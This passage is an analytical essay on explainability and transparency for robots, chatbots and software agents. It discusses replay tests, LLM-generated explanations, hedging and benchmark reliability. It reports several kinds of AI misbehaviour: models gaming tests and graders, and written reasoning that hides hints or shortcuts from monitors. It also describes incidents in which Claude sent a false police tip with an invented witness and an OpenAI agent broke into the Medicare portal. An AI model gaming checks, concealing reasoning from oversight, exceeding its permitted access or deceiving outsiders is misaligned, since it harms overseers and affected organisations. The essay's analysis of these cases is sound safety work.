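A robot can easily give a faithful explanation when it reports the plan it is executing. R5's display lit up "Roam" because the software that chose the robot's actions had just run Roam. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar arrangement for agents built around beliefs, desires and intentions. Such an agent stores its picture of the world as "beliefs" and the desires it is pursuing as "goals", and logs both alongside its actions. When someone asks about an action, a program searches the log for the beliefs and goals behind it. If the delivery robot worked this way, its log might contain the goal "reach the ward" and the belief "lift 2 is closed", and the robot could give these as its reasons for taking lift 4.

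That report would be faithful even if lift 2 had reopened, since the robot did act on its stored belief that the lift was closed. It could still mislead by omission, because the program has to select which entries to mention.

The problem is much larger when a trained neural network drives the robot. A vision-language-action model chooses movements through a huge number of calculations, none of which is labelled as representing the trolley. If a second model generates a reason for the stop from the robot's camera images, that reason is a guess, because the second model has no access to those calculations. Sado and colleagues note that explanations produced after the fact need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision.

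Such guesses may often be right. If trolleys cause 80% of the stops that happen near a trolley, a model that always names the trolley as the cause will be right about 80% of those stops. But it will be wrong about every unusual stop, which is the kind the engineer most needs to understand.

### Replaying the scene without the trolley

One way to check an explanation is to remove the factor it names and see whether the robot behaves differently. For the trolley, an engineer could

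1. record everything the robot received, including camera images, sensor readings and instructions,
2. run the robot's control software on the recording 100 times and count the stops, and
3. edit out the trolley, leave everything else the same, and count the stops in another 100 runs.

The repeats matter because some control software picks the robot's movements partly at random. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, the engineer can vary the robot's starting position slightly instead.

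| Stops with the trolley | Stops without it | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 95 in 100 | 5 in 100 | The trolley caused nearly all the stops |
| 95 in 100 | 50 in 100 | The trolley mattered, but so did something else |
| 95 in 100 | 94 in 100 | Either the trolley didn't matter or another cause was enough by itself |

In the second case, the trolley accounts for (95 − 50) / 95, or about 47%, of the stops that happened when it was there. This assumes that a trolley never makes the robot less likely to stop.

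A clear result shows that the trolley affected this software's decision in this scene, but not which feature of the trolley mattered. The network may react to shiny metal, and the robot might drive into a wooden trolley. In that case, the explanation "the trolley was in my way" would give people a false sense of safety. Replaying the scene with a wooden trolley would reveal this. The result also does not show that the explanation came from the decision process, because a second model could have guessed the right reason.

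Removing a trolley from an image may leave a strange patch that itself makes the robot stop. The engineer should therefore also edit out something irrelevant, such as a poster, and check that the number of stops stays the same.

The test can also reject a faithful explanation. Suppose a patient is standing beside the trolley, and either the patient or the trolley alone would be enough to stop the robot.

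| What is in the scene | Stops in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Trolley and patient | 98 |
| Patient only | 97 |
| Trolley only | 96 |
| Neither | 3 |

Removing only the trolley makes almost no difference, and neither does removing only the patient. An engineer who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had caused the stop, because their effect shows only when both are removed. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of runs, since 10 possible causes give 1,024 scenes, or more than 100,000 runs at 100 runs per scene.

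Even the full table doesn't show whether the trolley or the person stopped the robot that day. If the software checks its range sensor first and looks for people only when the way is clear, a log would show that the trolley triggered the stop. If a single network processes the whole image at once, there may be no fact about which came first. A failed replay test is therefore a reason to look for a second cause before calling an explanation false.

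Researchers apply the same logic to software agents. *why do models task game* investigates why language models take shortcuts to earn credit without doing the task properly. For one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, it found that beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and credit for partial success all causally influenced this behaviour. Such causal evidence is a better guide to the model's motives than asking the model.

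### Robots that explain themselves with beliefs and desires

*Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* (Páez, 2020) discusses AI rationalisation, a method in which a robot gives the explanation a human might have given for the same action. Ehsan and others, who developed the method, do not aim for faithful explanations. They accept some loss of accuracy in return for quick explanations that non-experts find natural and satisfying.

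The philosopher Páez uses "mindreading" to mean attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to a robot to explain and predict what it does. Someone who thinks "it wants to get past me" can predict that the robot will move once there is room. Páez grants that such attributions make robots easier to deal with, but argues that there is too little evidence to show to what extent people really make them or whether they increase trust. Brain-imaging studies conflict, and a 2011 review of experiments found that a robot's performance influenced trust the most.

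Páez's main argument supposes that mindreading does build trust, which gives designers a reason to make robots talk as though they had human minds. But the resulting rationalisations are, strictly speaking, false accounts of how the robot reached its decision, and the robot presents them without a disclaimer. "In a sense, we have created lying robots," Páez writes. The features that make a robot seem easy to understand may also make the real causes of its decisions harder to find.

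One objection is that humans also often make up plausible reasons for what they did, and Zerilli and others have argued that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. Páez considers a similar defence from the philosophy of testimony, which holds that we are entitled to believe what others tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it, since we could hardly communicate otherwise. Users might treat a robot's explanations the same way. Páez replies that this is not enough in law, finance or medicine, where people need the stated reasons to match the real process. The defence also depends on listeners being able to notice when something is wrong, and a fluent robot may give them few signs.

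Another objection is that talk of beliefs is sometimes accurate. If a robot has a stored entry that lift 2 is closed and its planner used that entry, "I believed lift 2 was closed" reasonably describes what happened. Páez's charge applies to explanations written to sound human, whatever their wording. The designers are responsible for such an explanation because they know it is invented, though it may seem odd to call the robot a liar when it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

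Páez suggests that live displays such as R5's are a promising alternative, partly because they make it difficult to think of a robot as having a human-like mind. The R5 experiments do not support that reason, because people who saw the display were no less likely to say that the robot was thinking. The display's advantage is that it faithfully showed how the robot was making its decisions.

### Who could accept a useful simplification?

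Páez thinks whether an inaccurate account is acceptable depends on how useful it is to a particular person and how much harm it might do, with no formula for weighing the two. Someone who wants company from a robot may not care how it chooses its words. A rationalisation doesn't help a developer looking for a fault. Doctors and regulators need to know how a companion robot reaches its decisions, even if the patient does not, because the robot may harm a vulnerable person's mental health.

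The robot in the hospital corridor stops for anything within half a metre and cannot tell a person from a bag. A visitor could accept "I am waiting for you to pass" if stepping aside always made the robot move, but it will stay stopped if the visitor leaves a bag behind. "Waiting for this space to clear" is just as short, and it is true. It simplifies the decision by leaving out the sensors, whereas "I am waiting for you to pass" invents a courteous motive without being more useful.

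The nurse can accept a simplified explanation if it leads to the right decision about the medicines. "Something is in the way" is good enough if the blockage is likely to clear, but not if the real cause is a failing sensor that will keep the robot there all afternoon. A patient at home might enjoy hearing a companion robot say "I was worried about you", but using the sentence to hide monitoring would be unacceptable.

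Safety certifiers and accident investigators should not accept explanations that are even partly made up. They have to decide whether the robot will do the same thing again, and an invented reason could lead them to look for the wrong fault.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models have made it easy to produce explanations in ordinary words. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that give a language model a robot's logs, camera images, records of past runs or behaviour trees (branching plans that the robot follows). Usually, a program first retrieves the records that seem relevant to a person's question, and the language model then writes an answer from them.

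Generating the answer from the robot's logs ties it to evidence, but the evidence may be incomplete. If the log contains only "stopped, 10:42", any reason the language model gives is a guess. If the program retrieves an entry about a trolley but misses one about a faulty sensor, the answer will attribute the stop to the trolley. The language model may also add details that aren't in any of the records.

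Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues try to limit this by using logical rules to work out the facts before a language model puts them into words. They use an ontology, a formal description of categories and relations from which software can draw conclusions. They tested the method on 18 runs of a task in which a robot and a person inspected a tray of 12 metal computer-drive cases. The robot left any case it was unsure about for the person to check.

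For each run, the software recorded the total time, the number of inspections and how often the robot had been unsure. For each measure, it then found the narrowest range that covered at least 68% of the runs (13 of the 18). A run was "typical" only if all three measures fell within these ranges. The software used rules to compare the runs in pairs and produce an accurate but long-winded text. A language model then rewrote the text to be shorter and easier to read without changing its meaning.

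In one example, the final version reports that plan X took 28.20 time units, had 12 tasks and cost 0, while plan Y took 40.35, had 18 tasks and cost 3, and that only X was typical. At the most detailed setting, the rewriting cut the average text from 1,789 words to 132, which would reduce listening time at a normal pace from 12 minutes to less than one.

The explanation is more likely to be faithful because the language model does not decide which run was faster or whether it was typical. Anyone who doubts a claim can check it against the stored facts. But the rewriting can still introduce errors, and the researchers' test would miss some of them. They checked whether the meaning had survived by comparing how often words appeared in the two texts. "Plan X is cheaper than plan Y" and "plan Y is cheaper than plan X" contradict each other but would get a perfect score because they contain the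 same words. The average score at the most detailed setting was 0.79 out of 1, which shows that the texts used similar words.

The explanations also describe how two runs differed, but contain little about why the robot acted as it did. A trained vision model assessed whether each case was damaged. The records show that its result was uncertain three times in one run, but not what in the images caused this, so an ontology cannot supply the cause. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues did not test the explanations on users, but they found that one ran to 941 words and was harder to read than the original. They therefore advise people to inspect the output before relying on it.

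### Saying everything or only what is certain

When a robot's records do not fully show why it did something, an explanation can list every possible reason or only the certain ones. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) call the first option "completeness" and the second "soundness" in *Explain Yourself*. Their chat program, MIRIAM, answers an operator's questions about a remote underwater vehicle.

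In one example, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. MIRIAM replies that it may be getting a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth, both with medium confidence. When the operator asks again later, MIRIAM has more information and gives only the GPS fix as the reason, with high confidence. "High" means above 80%, "medium" means 40% to 80% and "low" means below 40%.

If MIRIAM had given only reasons with high confidence, it would not have answered the operator's first question. No answer may be better than a wrong one, but the operator would not have learned that both likely reasons were harmless. But a long list of unlikely reasons could make the one that mattered easy to miss. A sensible compromise is to list a less certain reason if it would change what the person does. If there is a 60% chance that a delivery robot is waiting for a trolley to move and a 30% chance that its brakes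 have jammed, it should tell the nurse about the brakes too, because a jammed robot will not arrive.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues report informal feedback that words such as "probable" may reduce people's confidence in the system, so such words might be unsuitable for high-risk work. The researchers had not yet compared explanations with and without these words with users. But people should be less confident when the system is unsure, especially if a mistake could do serious harm.

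MIRIAM may also report high confidence in an explanation when the vehicle acted for a different reason. Its explanations come from an expert who watched videos of missions and explained the vehicle's behaviour aloud. The researchers turned the expert's account into a decision tree, which MIRIAM checks against the current mission. This works with any kind of control software, even a neural network, because MIRIAM doesn't examine the software itself. For the same reason, "high confidence" means only that the expert's account fits the situation well.

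### Can people predict a model from its own explanation?

A language model can also explain its own answers. It might have an advantage over an outside observer, since the same network produces both the answer and the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations help people in practice.

In a user study, 28 people saw a yes-or-no question and the answer given by GPT-4, an older model, then predicted its answer to a related question. For instance, the first question might be whether all birds fly, and the second whether some birds do. People predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

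| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Accuracy rose by only two percentage points, which could well be due to chance, while confidence rose by more than a point. Hong and Roth's summary that explanations "consistently improve" people's accuracy overstates the result, since accuracy fell slightly with one type of follow-up question. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time, but the gap is still concerning because people felt much better able to predict the model when their predictions had barely improved.

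Participants' comments help explain this. Explanations were useful when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question, and could do harm when they contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One participant reasoned that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of an explanation turning a correct prediction into a wrong one.

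Other language models also made the predictions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. A company that tested its explanations only on language models could therefore greatly overestimate how much the explanations help people.

An explanation can help people predict what a model will do without being faithful to how the model decides, and Hong and Roth do not claim that the explanations were faithful. For example, "it wants to get past me" is a false explanation of the corridor robot's behaviour, but it still helps people predict what the robot will do.

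### What written reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text as the model works, rather like R5's display, but it is only more text from the same network. It may influence the answer but leave out other factors that also influenced it.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an early test by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. If a model changed its answer to match a hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful explanation would mention the hint. This test reverses the replay test by adding a factor instead of removing one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

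Written reasoning can still help people detect misconduct. Naru News also describes OpenAI research on a model that cheated by ending software tests early so that they seemed to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one also given its reasoning caught 95%.

Training can destroy this advantage. Google reported an example in October 2026, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described how the company had tested its new model. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from the accompanying safety report. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated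 with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, although signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%.

To see how misleading this could be, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would think the problem had shrunk by about 10%, when it had grown by 26%. Under the penalty, the model could score better by either not taking shortcuts or not mentioning them. In a similar run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

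Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for "chain of thought", or written reasoning) warns that people may see a model behave badly and wrongly conclude from its reasoning that it did not mean to. Later models that learn from such reasoning could inherit the habit.

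Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor and rewarded them for reasoning that was informative about their own output. Monitoring improved in all three, and the reasoning became more consistent with the output. However, consistent reasoning is not necessarily faithful. "There is a trolley, so I will stop" is consistent with stopping even if the robot stopped because of a reflection.

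### Decision displays for robots driven by neural networks

Decision transparency is still partly possible when a neural network controls the robot. The robot can record its instructions, its sensor readings and the movement it chose, but it has no readable record of why those inputs led to that movement. A language model can suggest a reason, but the display should distinguish records from guesses. For the corridor robot, it might read, "Stopped at 10:42. Left sensor: 0.40 m. Possible reason, not confirmed: the trolley."

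The manufacturer could also use replays to find out how often such reasons are right. Suppose it tests 200 explanations, and in 150 cases removing the named factor prevents the stop. In 20 of the other 50, removing a second factor as well shows that each was sufficient on its own. Then between 75% and 85% of the explanations named something that could account for the stop. The manufacturer should report the figure for unusual stops separately, because always blaming the most common cause would produce a good average.

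If the robot's model writes out its reasoning, engineers could show that text too, but they should not treat a lack of warning signs in it as evidence that nothing is wrong. They should also avoid penalising the model for what it writes there. The robot has to keep the sensor data from before each incident, despite the loss of privacy, because an investigator cannot replay the incident from the robot's explanation alone.

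## Applying the same aims to chatbots and software agents

IEEE 7001 covers chatbots as autonomous systems. A chatbot answers people in text or speech. A software agent also takes actions through computer tools and accounts, for example by filling in web forms. Both usually run on a language model. An assessor can give a chatbot a level under the standard, but this doesn't show that reaching the level would help anyone who uses it.

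The case for setting the same aims for this software as for robots rests on five premises:

1. People form mental models of these systems and use them to decide when to rely on them.
2. Someone can state the system's type and purpose, and fit the information to each person's role.
3. Someone can report how reliable the system is at the task in hand.
4. Someone can notice departures from expected behaviour and report them.
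5. People can inspect the system's decisions.

### What people expect a chatbot to find easy

Suppose the hospital with the delivery robot also gives its nurses a chatbot. One morning the chatbot solves a difficult rota problem. That afternoon a nurse sends it a photo of a tray of pills and asks how many there are. The nurse expects the right answer because counting is much easier than planning a rota.

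Tasks that are easy for people are often hard for language models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave people and models short questions that need no expertise. Across 19 kinds of task, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest tasks. The comparison is only rough, because people answered a larger set of questions than the models did, and the researchers had written all the questions to make models fail.

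Experience corrects this mistake only slowly. Each question in the final test had four versions that differed in details such as names or layout. When one of the 12 best models failed a version, it usually got the other three right on every try. So if the nurse sees the chatbot count three trays correctly, she learns little about how it will do on a fourth, similar-looking tray.

The first premise is still true, because people form expectations of chatbots. In August 2025 some users correctly reported that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three infrastructure bugs. Users could notice it only because they had an idea of how Claude normally answered.

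Designers need to revise the information they give to correct a user's mental model. A robot's wheels and sensors give some clues to what it can do, whereas fluent text suggests humanlike strengths and weaknesses. A nurse would gain more from the warning "may miscount objects in photographs, especially if they overlap" than from a description of how neural networks work. The warning about overlap has some support, since 16% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined involved partly hidden or overlapping objects.

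### A system with no single purpose

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine applies unchanged to chatbots, and Article 50 already imposes it. This duty matters more for chatbots than for most robots, because people in a text conversation can't see motors or joints that would show them they are dealing with a machine.

A language model's purpose is harder to state than that of the delivery robot, which carries supplies. The same model can draft a letter, check a prescription or run a shop's complaints desk, and its purpose in a particular place depends on several parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both.

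A useful statement of purpose would therefore describe both the underlying model and what the organisation deploying it has set it up to do. The hospital's chatbot might open with "This assistant runs on a general-purpose model. The hospital has set it up to answer questions about medicines in stock. Do not use it to calculate doses." The model's maker could not have written the second and third sentences, because it doesn't know what the hospital wants. The hospital should also disclose any instruction that works against the user. If a pharmacy chain tells its chatbot to recommend the chain's own brand, "here to help you choose a medicine" is true but incomplete, like calling a monitoring robot a companion.

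The parties also have different claims on the model. The hospital wants it to follow the hospital's instructions. The nurse wants an honest answer, even if the hospital would prefer a different one. A patient whose medicine chart the nurse uploads has an interest in privacy and accuracy but takes no part in the conversation.

### Model Spec, constitution and system card

The long documents that AI companies publish about their models come closest to a general statement of purpose. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI uses "honesty and transparency" to mean that a model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A chain of command sets out which instructions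 apply when they conflict.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec records how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but a model may not behave that way. It is most useful for working out whether odd behaviour is a fault or a policy, a problem the operator of Lyons's hovering rescue robot also faced. If the chatbot refuses a request, a nurse who knows the Spec may be able to tell whether OpenAI intended the refusal.

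The Spec is less helpful in borderline cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Users are most likely to need an explanation in those situations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a reader or a model what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, though he considers the earlier version solid and the new one similar to it.

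A new subsection explains how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform a model's understanding of what a person wants. This may even make models harder to predict. Two nurses could ask the same question and get different answers, without either knowing that the model had used something from an earlier week. A chatbot that does this should show which memories it used.

Anthropic's counterpart is the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, written mainly for the model itself. It also distinguishes between the company, businesses that build on the model, and users, and it asks Claude to consider others affected by its work. It gives users some protections that businesses cannot switch off. For example, Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

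A system card reports what a company found when it tested a particular model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model, covers subjects including the model's safeguards, its safety when working autonomously, its tendency to pass tests by finding shortcuts and its potential for misuse. Unlike the Spec and the constitution, the card therefore provides evidence about behaviour.

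| Document | Business deploying the model | User | Outsider whom the model affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | How much control its instructions give it | Which instructions should win in a conflict | That OpenAI wants the model to take account of them |
| Claude's constitution | The same, for Claude | Which protections a business cannot remove | That Anthropic wants Claude to consider them |
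| System card | Test results to compare before choosing a model | Little about the task they have in mind | Evidence of general risks, but no notice of an incident |

The second premise holds once the statement of purpose has layers. But the last column shows a gap, because a company can instruct a model to consider outsiders without telling them anything.

### Why an average does not show whether this answer is right

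A nurse who sees a count of 23 tablets on a screen wants to know whether that count is correct. Kelly and colleagues' test shows why a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is not enough to establish that. They gave 18 models 544 questions, in 136 groups of four versions, and ran each question six times. They used the results to calculate how often a model would be right once and how often it would be right every time.

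| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on all four tries at all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries, but averaged only 86% on the strictest measure, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. The single-try score is the relevant one for a nurse who asks a question once, while the strictest measure matters to a pharmacy that wants to leave the chatbot to process similar photographs all day.

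GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978 multiplied by itself 16 times), but it did so 92.4% of the time. Only about 0.4% of questions got a mixture of right and wrong answers over four tries, so asking it again would expose very few errors. For GPT-6 Luna, the weaker model, the share was 24.5%, which makes repeating a question and comparing the answers a much better check.

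An average also combines tasks of very different difficulty, like the robot's runs in quiet and crowded corridors. Suppose the hospital's chatbot answers 900 written questions with 99% accuracy and 100 questions about photographs with 80% accuracy. Its average accuracy is 97.1%, or about one error in 34 answers, but the nurse with the tray faces one error in five. The models in the test did vary by type of task. On the strict measure, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.3% on mathematical and symbolic tasks and 62.4% on vision tasks.

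For the robot, the remedy was to report the success rate on runs like the present one, but for a chatbot this works only with broad categories. One group of spatial questions had four versions, which the researchers had checked for the same logic and unambiguous answers. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same version, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions together drew only 11 in 324. A person who saw only those three would have had no reason to expect more errors on the fourth.

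These results don't show that the nurse should prefer a colleague's count to the chatbot's. People working without calculators or other aids got 90.8% of the first versions right, which is below the best models' scores. They scored lower even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three people in four could solve. Each person answered once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. The researchers also selected questions that some model had already failed, so chatbots probably make fewer errors in everyday use.

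Someone also has to record how often the chatbot is right. A delivery robot can confirm its arrival by scanning a barcode, but a chatbot usually isn't told whether its answer was correct. The hospital could ask a pharmacist to check 200 answers a month. If 190 were right, the true rate would probably be between 91% and 97%. The pharmacist could also report results for written questions and photographs separately.

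The count would apply only to the version and settings the nurse was using. On the strict measure, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with almost no reasoning and 44.7% at its high reasoning setting. If the supplier lowered the setting to save money, the hospital's figure could immediately become useless. The third premise therefore holds for a broad category of task, but not for an individual answer unless the chatbot can supply a trustworthy confidence figure.

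### What a hedge is worth

Chatbots more often express doubt in words, such as "I may have missed one", than in percentages. Kelly and colleagues measured how often wrong answers came with such a hedge. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A separate language model labelled the answers. When a different model did the labelling, it detected less hedging, but the order of the companies was the same.

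These figures don't establish that Anthropic's models give the best warnings, because the researchers did not measure how often the models also hedge when they are right. Suppose a chatbot gives 2,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and hedges on 39 of the wrong ones. If it also hedges on 39% of the 1,900 correct answers, its hedges don't help users tell which answers are wrong.

| Share of correct answers with a hedge | Hedged and wrong | Hedged and right | Chance that a hedged answer is wrong |
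|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39 | 38 | 51% |
| 30% | 39 | 570 | 6% |

In the first row, a hedge is a very good reason to count the tablets by hand. A hedge in the second row is nearly useless, because 5% of all the answers are wrong anyway. In both rows, 61 wrong answers come without a hedge.

Participants in Conlon and colleagues' experiment tended to follow a robot's confidence labels even when the labels were random. Hong and Roth's participants became more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations but predicted its answers hardly any better. Although neither experiment tested ordinary hedging in a chatbot, both give companies a reason to check hedges against results before encouraging users to rely on them.

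Many of the wrong answers would also look reasonable. In 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A nurse would probably question a count of 230 tablets, but not a count of 23 when there are 24.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through their website about unsolved murders. The tip was from an invented witness who claimed to have seen someone matching a description near the street named on the page. Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages at the time.

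According to Anthropic, Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms (Hutchinson, 2026, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). A monitor that compared each action with this list might well have raised no alarm.

An alert based on the model's own predictions might also have failed because, as discussed earlier, a model can predict an action that would surprise a person. Filling in a form is an ordinary way to complete a task on a page that contains one, so the model could have given that action a high probability. A person reading "I may have information regarding this case" would have been shocked, but Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, and it told the police on 7 October.

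The police already had the tip in their records but found it only after Anthropic contacted them, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Officials have not explained why it went to spam. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that the name and contact fields were empty, so they could not have shown the police who was responsible.

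Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places the tip in a category of cases where a model submitted a sensitive form "when it should not have", and says the cases it reports had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the tip, but the public evidence suggests that the spam filter did more to limit the impact than any Anthropic safeguard. Without the filter, detectives might have spent time on the tip, or the victim's family might have heard of a new witness.

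It would have taken little effort to label the form "Automated test by Anthropic" and add a telephone number, and whoever opened it could then have deleted it and complained the next morning. The European Commission's guidelines already recommend that software agents disclose on whose behalf they act.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both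 public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the prime minister was angry about the delay.

| | False tip | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 18 July | 19 June |
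| Company found it | 28 September, after 72 days | By 12 August, within 54 days |
| Company told the organisation affected | 7 October, 9 days later | 10 September, at least 29 days later |
| Total delay | 81 days | 83 days |

The totals are almost equal, but the companies were slow at different stages. Anthropic took longer to find what its model had done and then reported it fairly quickly. OpenAI found the breach sooner but waited about a month or more to report it. Better monitoring would have helped more in Philadelphia, and a deadline for notifying outsiders more in Australia.

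OpenAI's email also shows that sending information does not ensure that the right people see it promptly. The company described a "security vulnerability" and sent the message to an inbox where the public reports security problems. Staff first saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. The email contained useful facts, including what the model had read and that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records. But a heading such as "our AI agent entered your system on 19 June" would have been harder to mistake for a routine bug report.

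### People who cannot ask

The Philadelphia police and Services Australia were each affected by an AI system that they weren't using and, unlike the visitor in the hospital corridor, couldn't see. IEEE 7001's category for the public and bystanders focuses on recognising an autonomous system and knowing what data it collects, which is little help to an organisation that doesn't know an agent has visited its website.

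The words "on request" in Theodorou and colleagues' definition leave the same gap, because outsiders cannot ask about an event they have not heard of. Whoever runs the agent must therefore notify them without being asked, and should tell them what the agent did and when, what it read or changed, what they should check, and whom to call.

The fourth premise is also only partly true of the company running the agent. Suppose a search of 2 billion past runs wrongly flags one run in 100,000. Checking the resulting 20,000 false alarms at ten minutes each would take one person about two years. This may partly explain why companies take weeks to find an incident, though it does not excuse a delay in reporting one they have already found.

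An alternative is to trigger alerts by the kind of action, whether or not anyone would find it surprising. For example, an agent could stop for human approval before it submits any form to an outside organisation. This rule would have caught the false tip, but the Medicare breach would have been harder to catch, because the agent sent its instructions through the same public interface it could properly have used to look up statistics.

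Chatbot users may notice a change, but they cannot easily tell a fault from bad luck. Anthropic admits that the first complaints in August 2025 were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and it opened an investigation only late that month. Suppose a bug doubles the share of bad answers from 1% to 2%. Someone who asks 20 questions can expect 0.2 bad answers before the bug and 0.4 after, and will probably see none either way. A company that checks 100,000 answers would see the number of bad ones rise from about 1,000 to 2,000. Chatbot companies can therefore detect such faults more easily than users can, and should announce them when they do.

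### Inspecting what an agent did

Software agents' actions are easier to record than robots' because each one is a command to a computer. A log can show exactly which page an agent opened, what it typed and when it pressed "submit". The part of decision transparency that concerns actions therefore applies to software agents unchanged, and may work better than it does for robots. For example, an investigator can check the log to see whether Claude sent the tip, instead of having to infer it from a blurred video.

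The reasons for a chatbot's or software agent's decisions are as hard to establish as those for robots driven by neural networks, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. Kelly and colleagues found an especially clear mismatch between reasoning and answer in some simple text tasks, where in 42 of 132 failures the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. Smaller models made most of the errors in these tasks.

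General explanations of an agent's behaviour also need testing. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic attributes most of the incidents it disclosed to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. This description would fit the OpenAI agent's move from one health body's data to another's, but it fits the false tip poorly because Claude's instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

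Engineers could investigate with the replay method, using a saved copy of the police website that cannot send anything. They might run the original task 100 times, then add "do not submit forms to real organisations" and run it another 100 times. If the number of false tips fell from 40 to 2, the missing instruction would account for most of them. That result would not explain why the model invented a witness, so the engineers should also try replacing the police form with a harmless one, such as a request for a gardening catalogue. If the model invented details just as often, that would suggest it was treating both forms as exercises.

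The fifth premise therefore holds for an agent's actions but needs revising for its reasons. A display for an agent should show its actions and its reasons separately, as the corridor robot's display should.

### Would it be better just to check the output?

A sceptic could accept all these revisions and still argue that transparency is the wrong aim for software. A forecast is useful when a nurse can't inspect a delivery before it arrives, but the nurse can check a chatbot's answer on the screen without any mental model of the system. Designers can also limit what an agent can do, and users don't need an alert about submitting forms if the agent can't submit them. Because models change so often, the sceptic would put effort into checks and restrictions rather than into describing the models.

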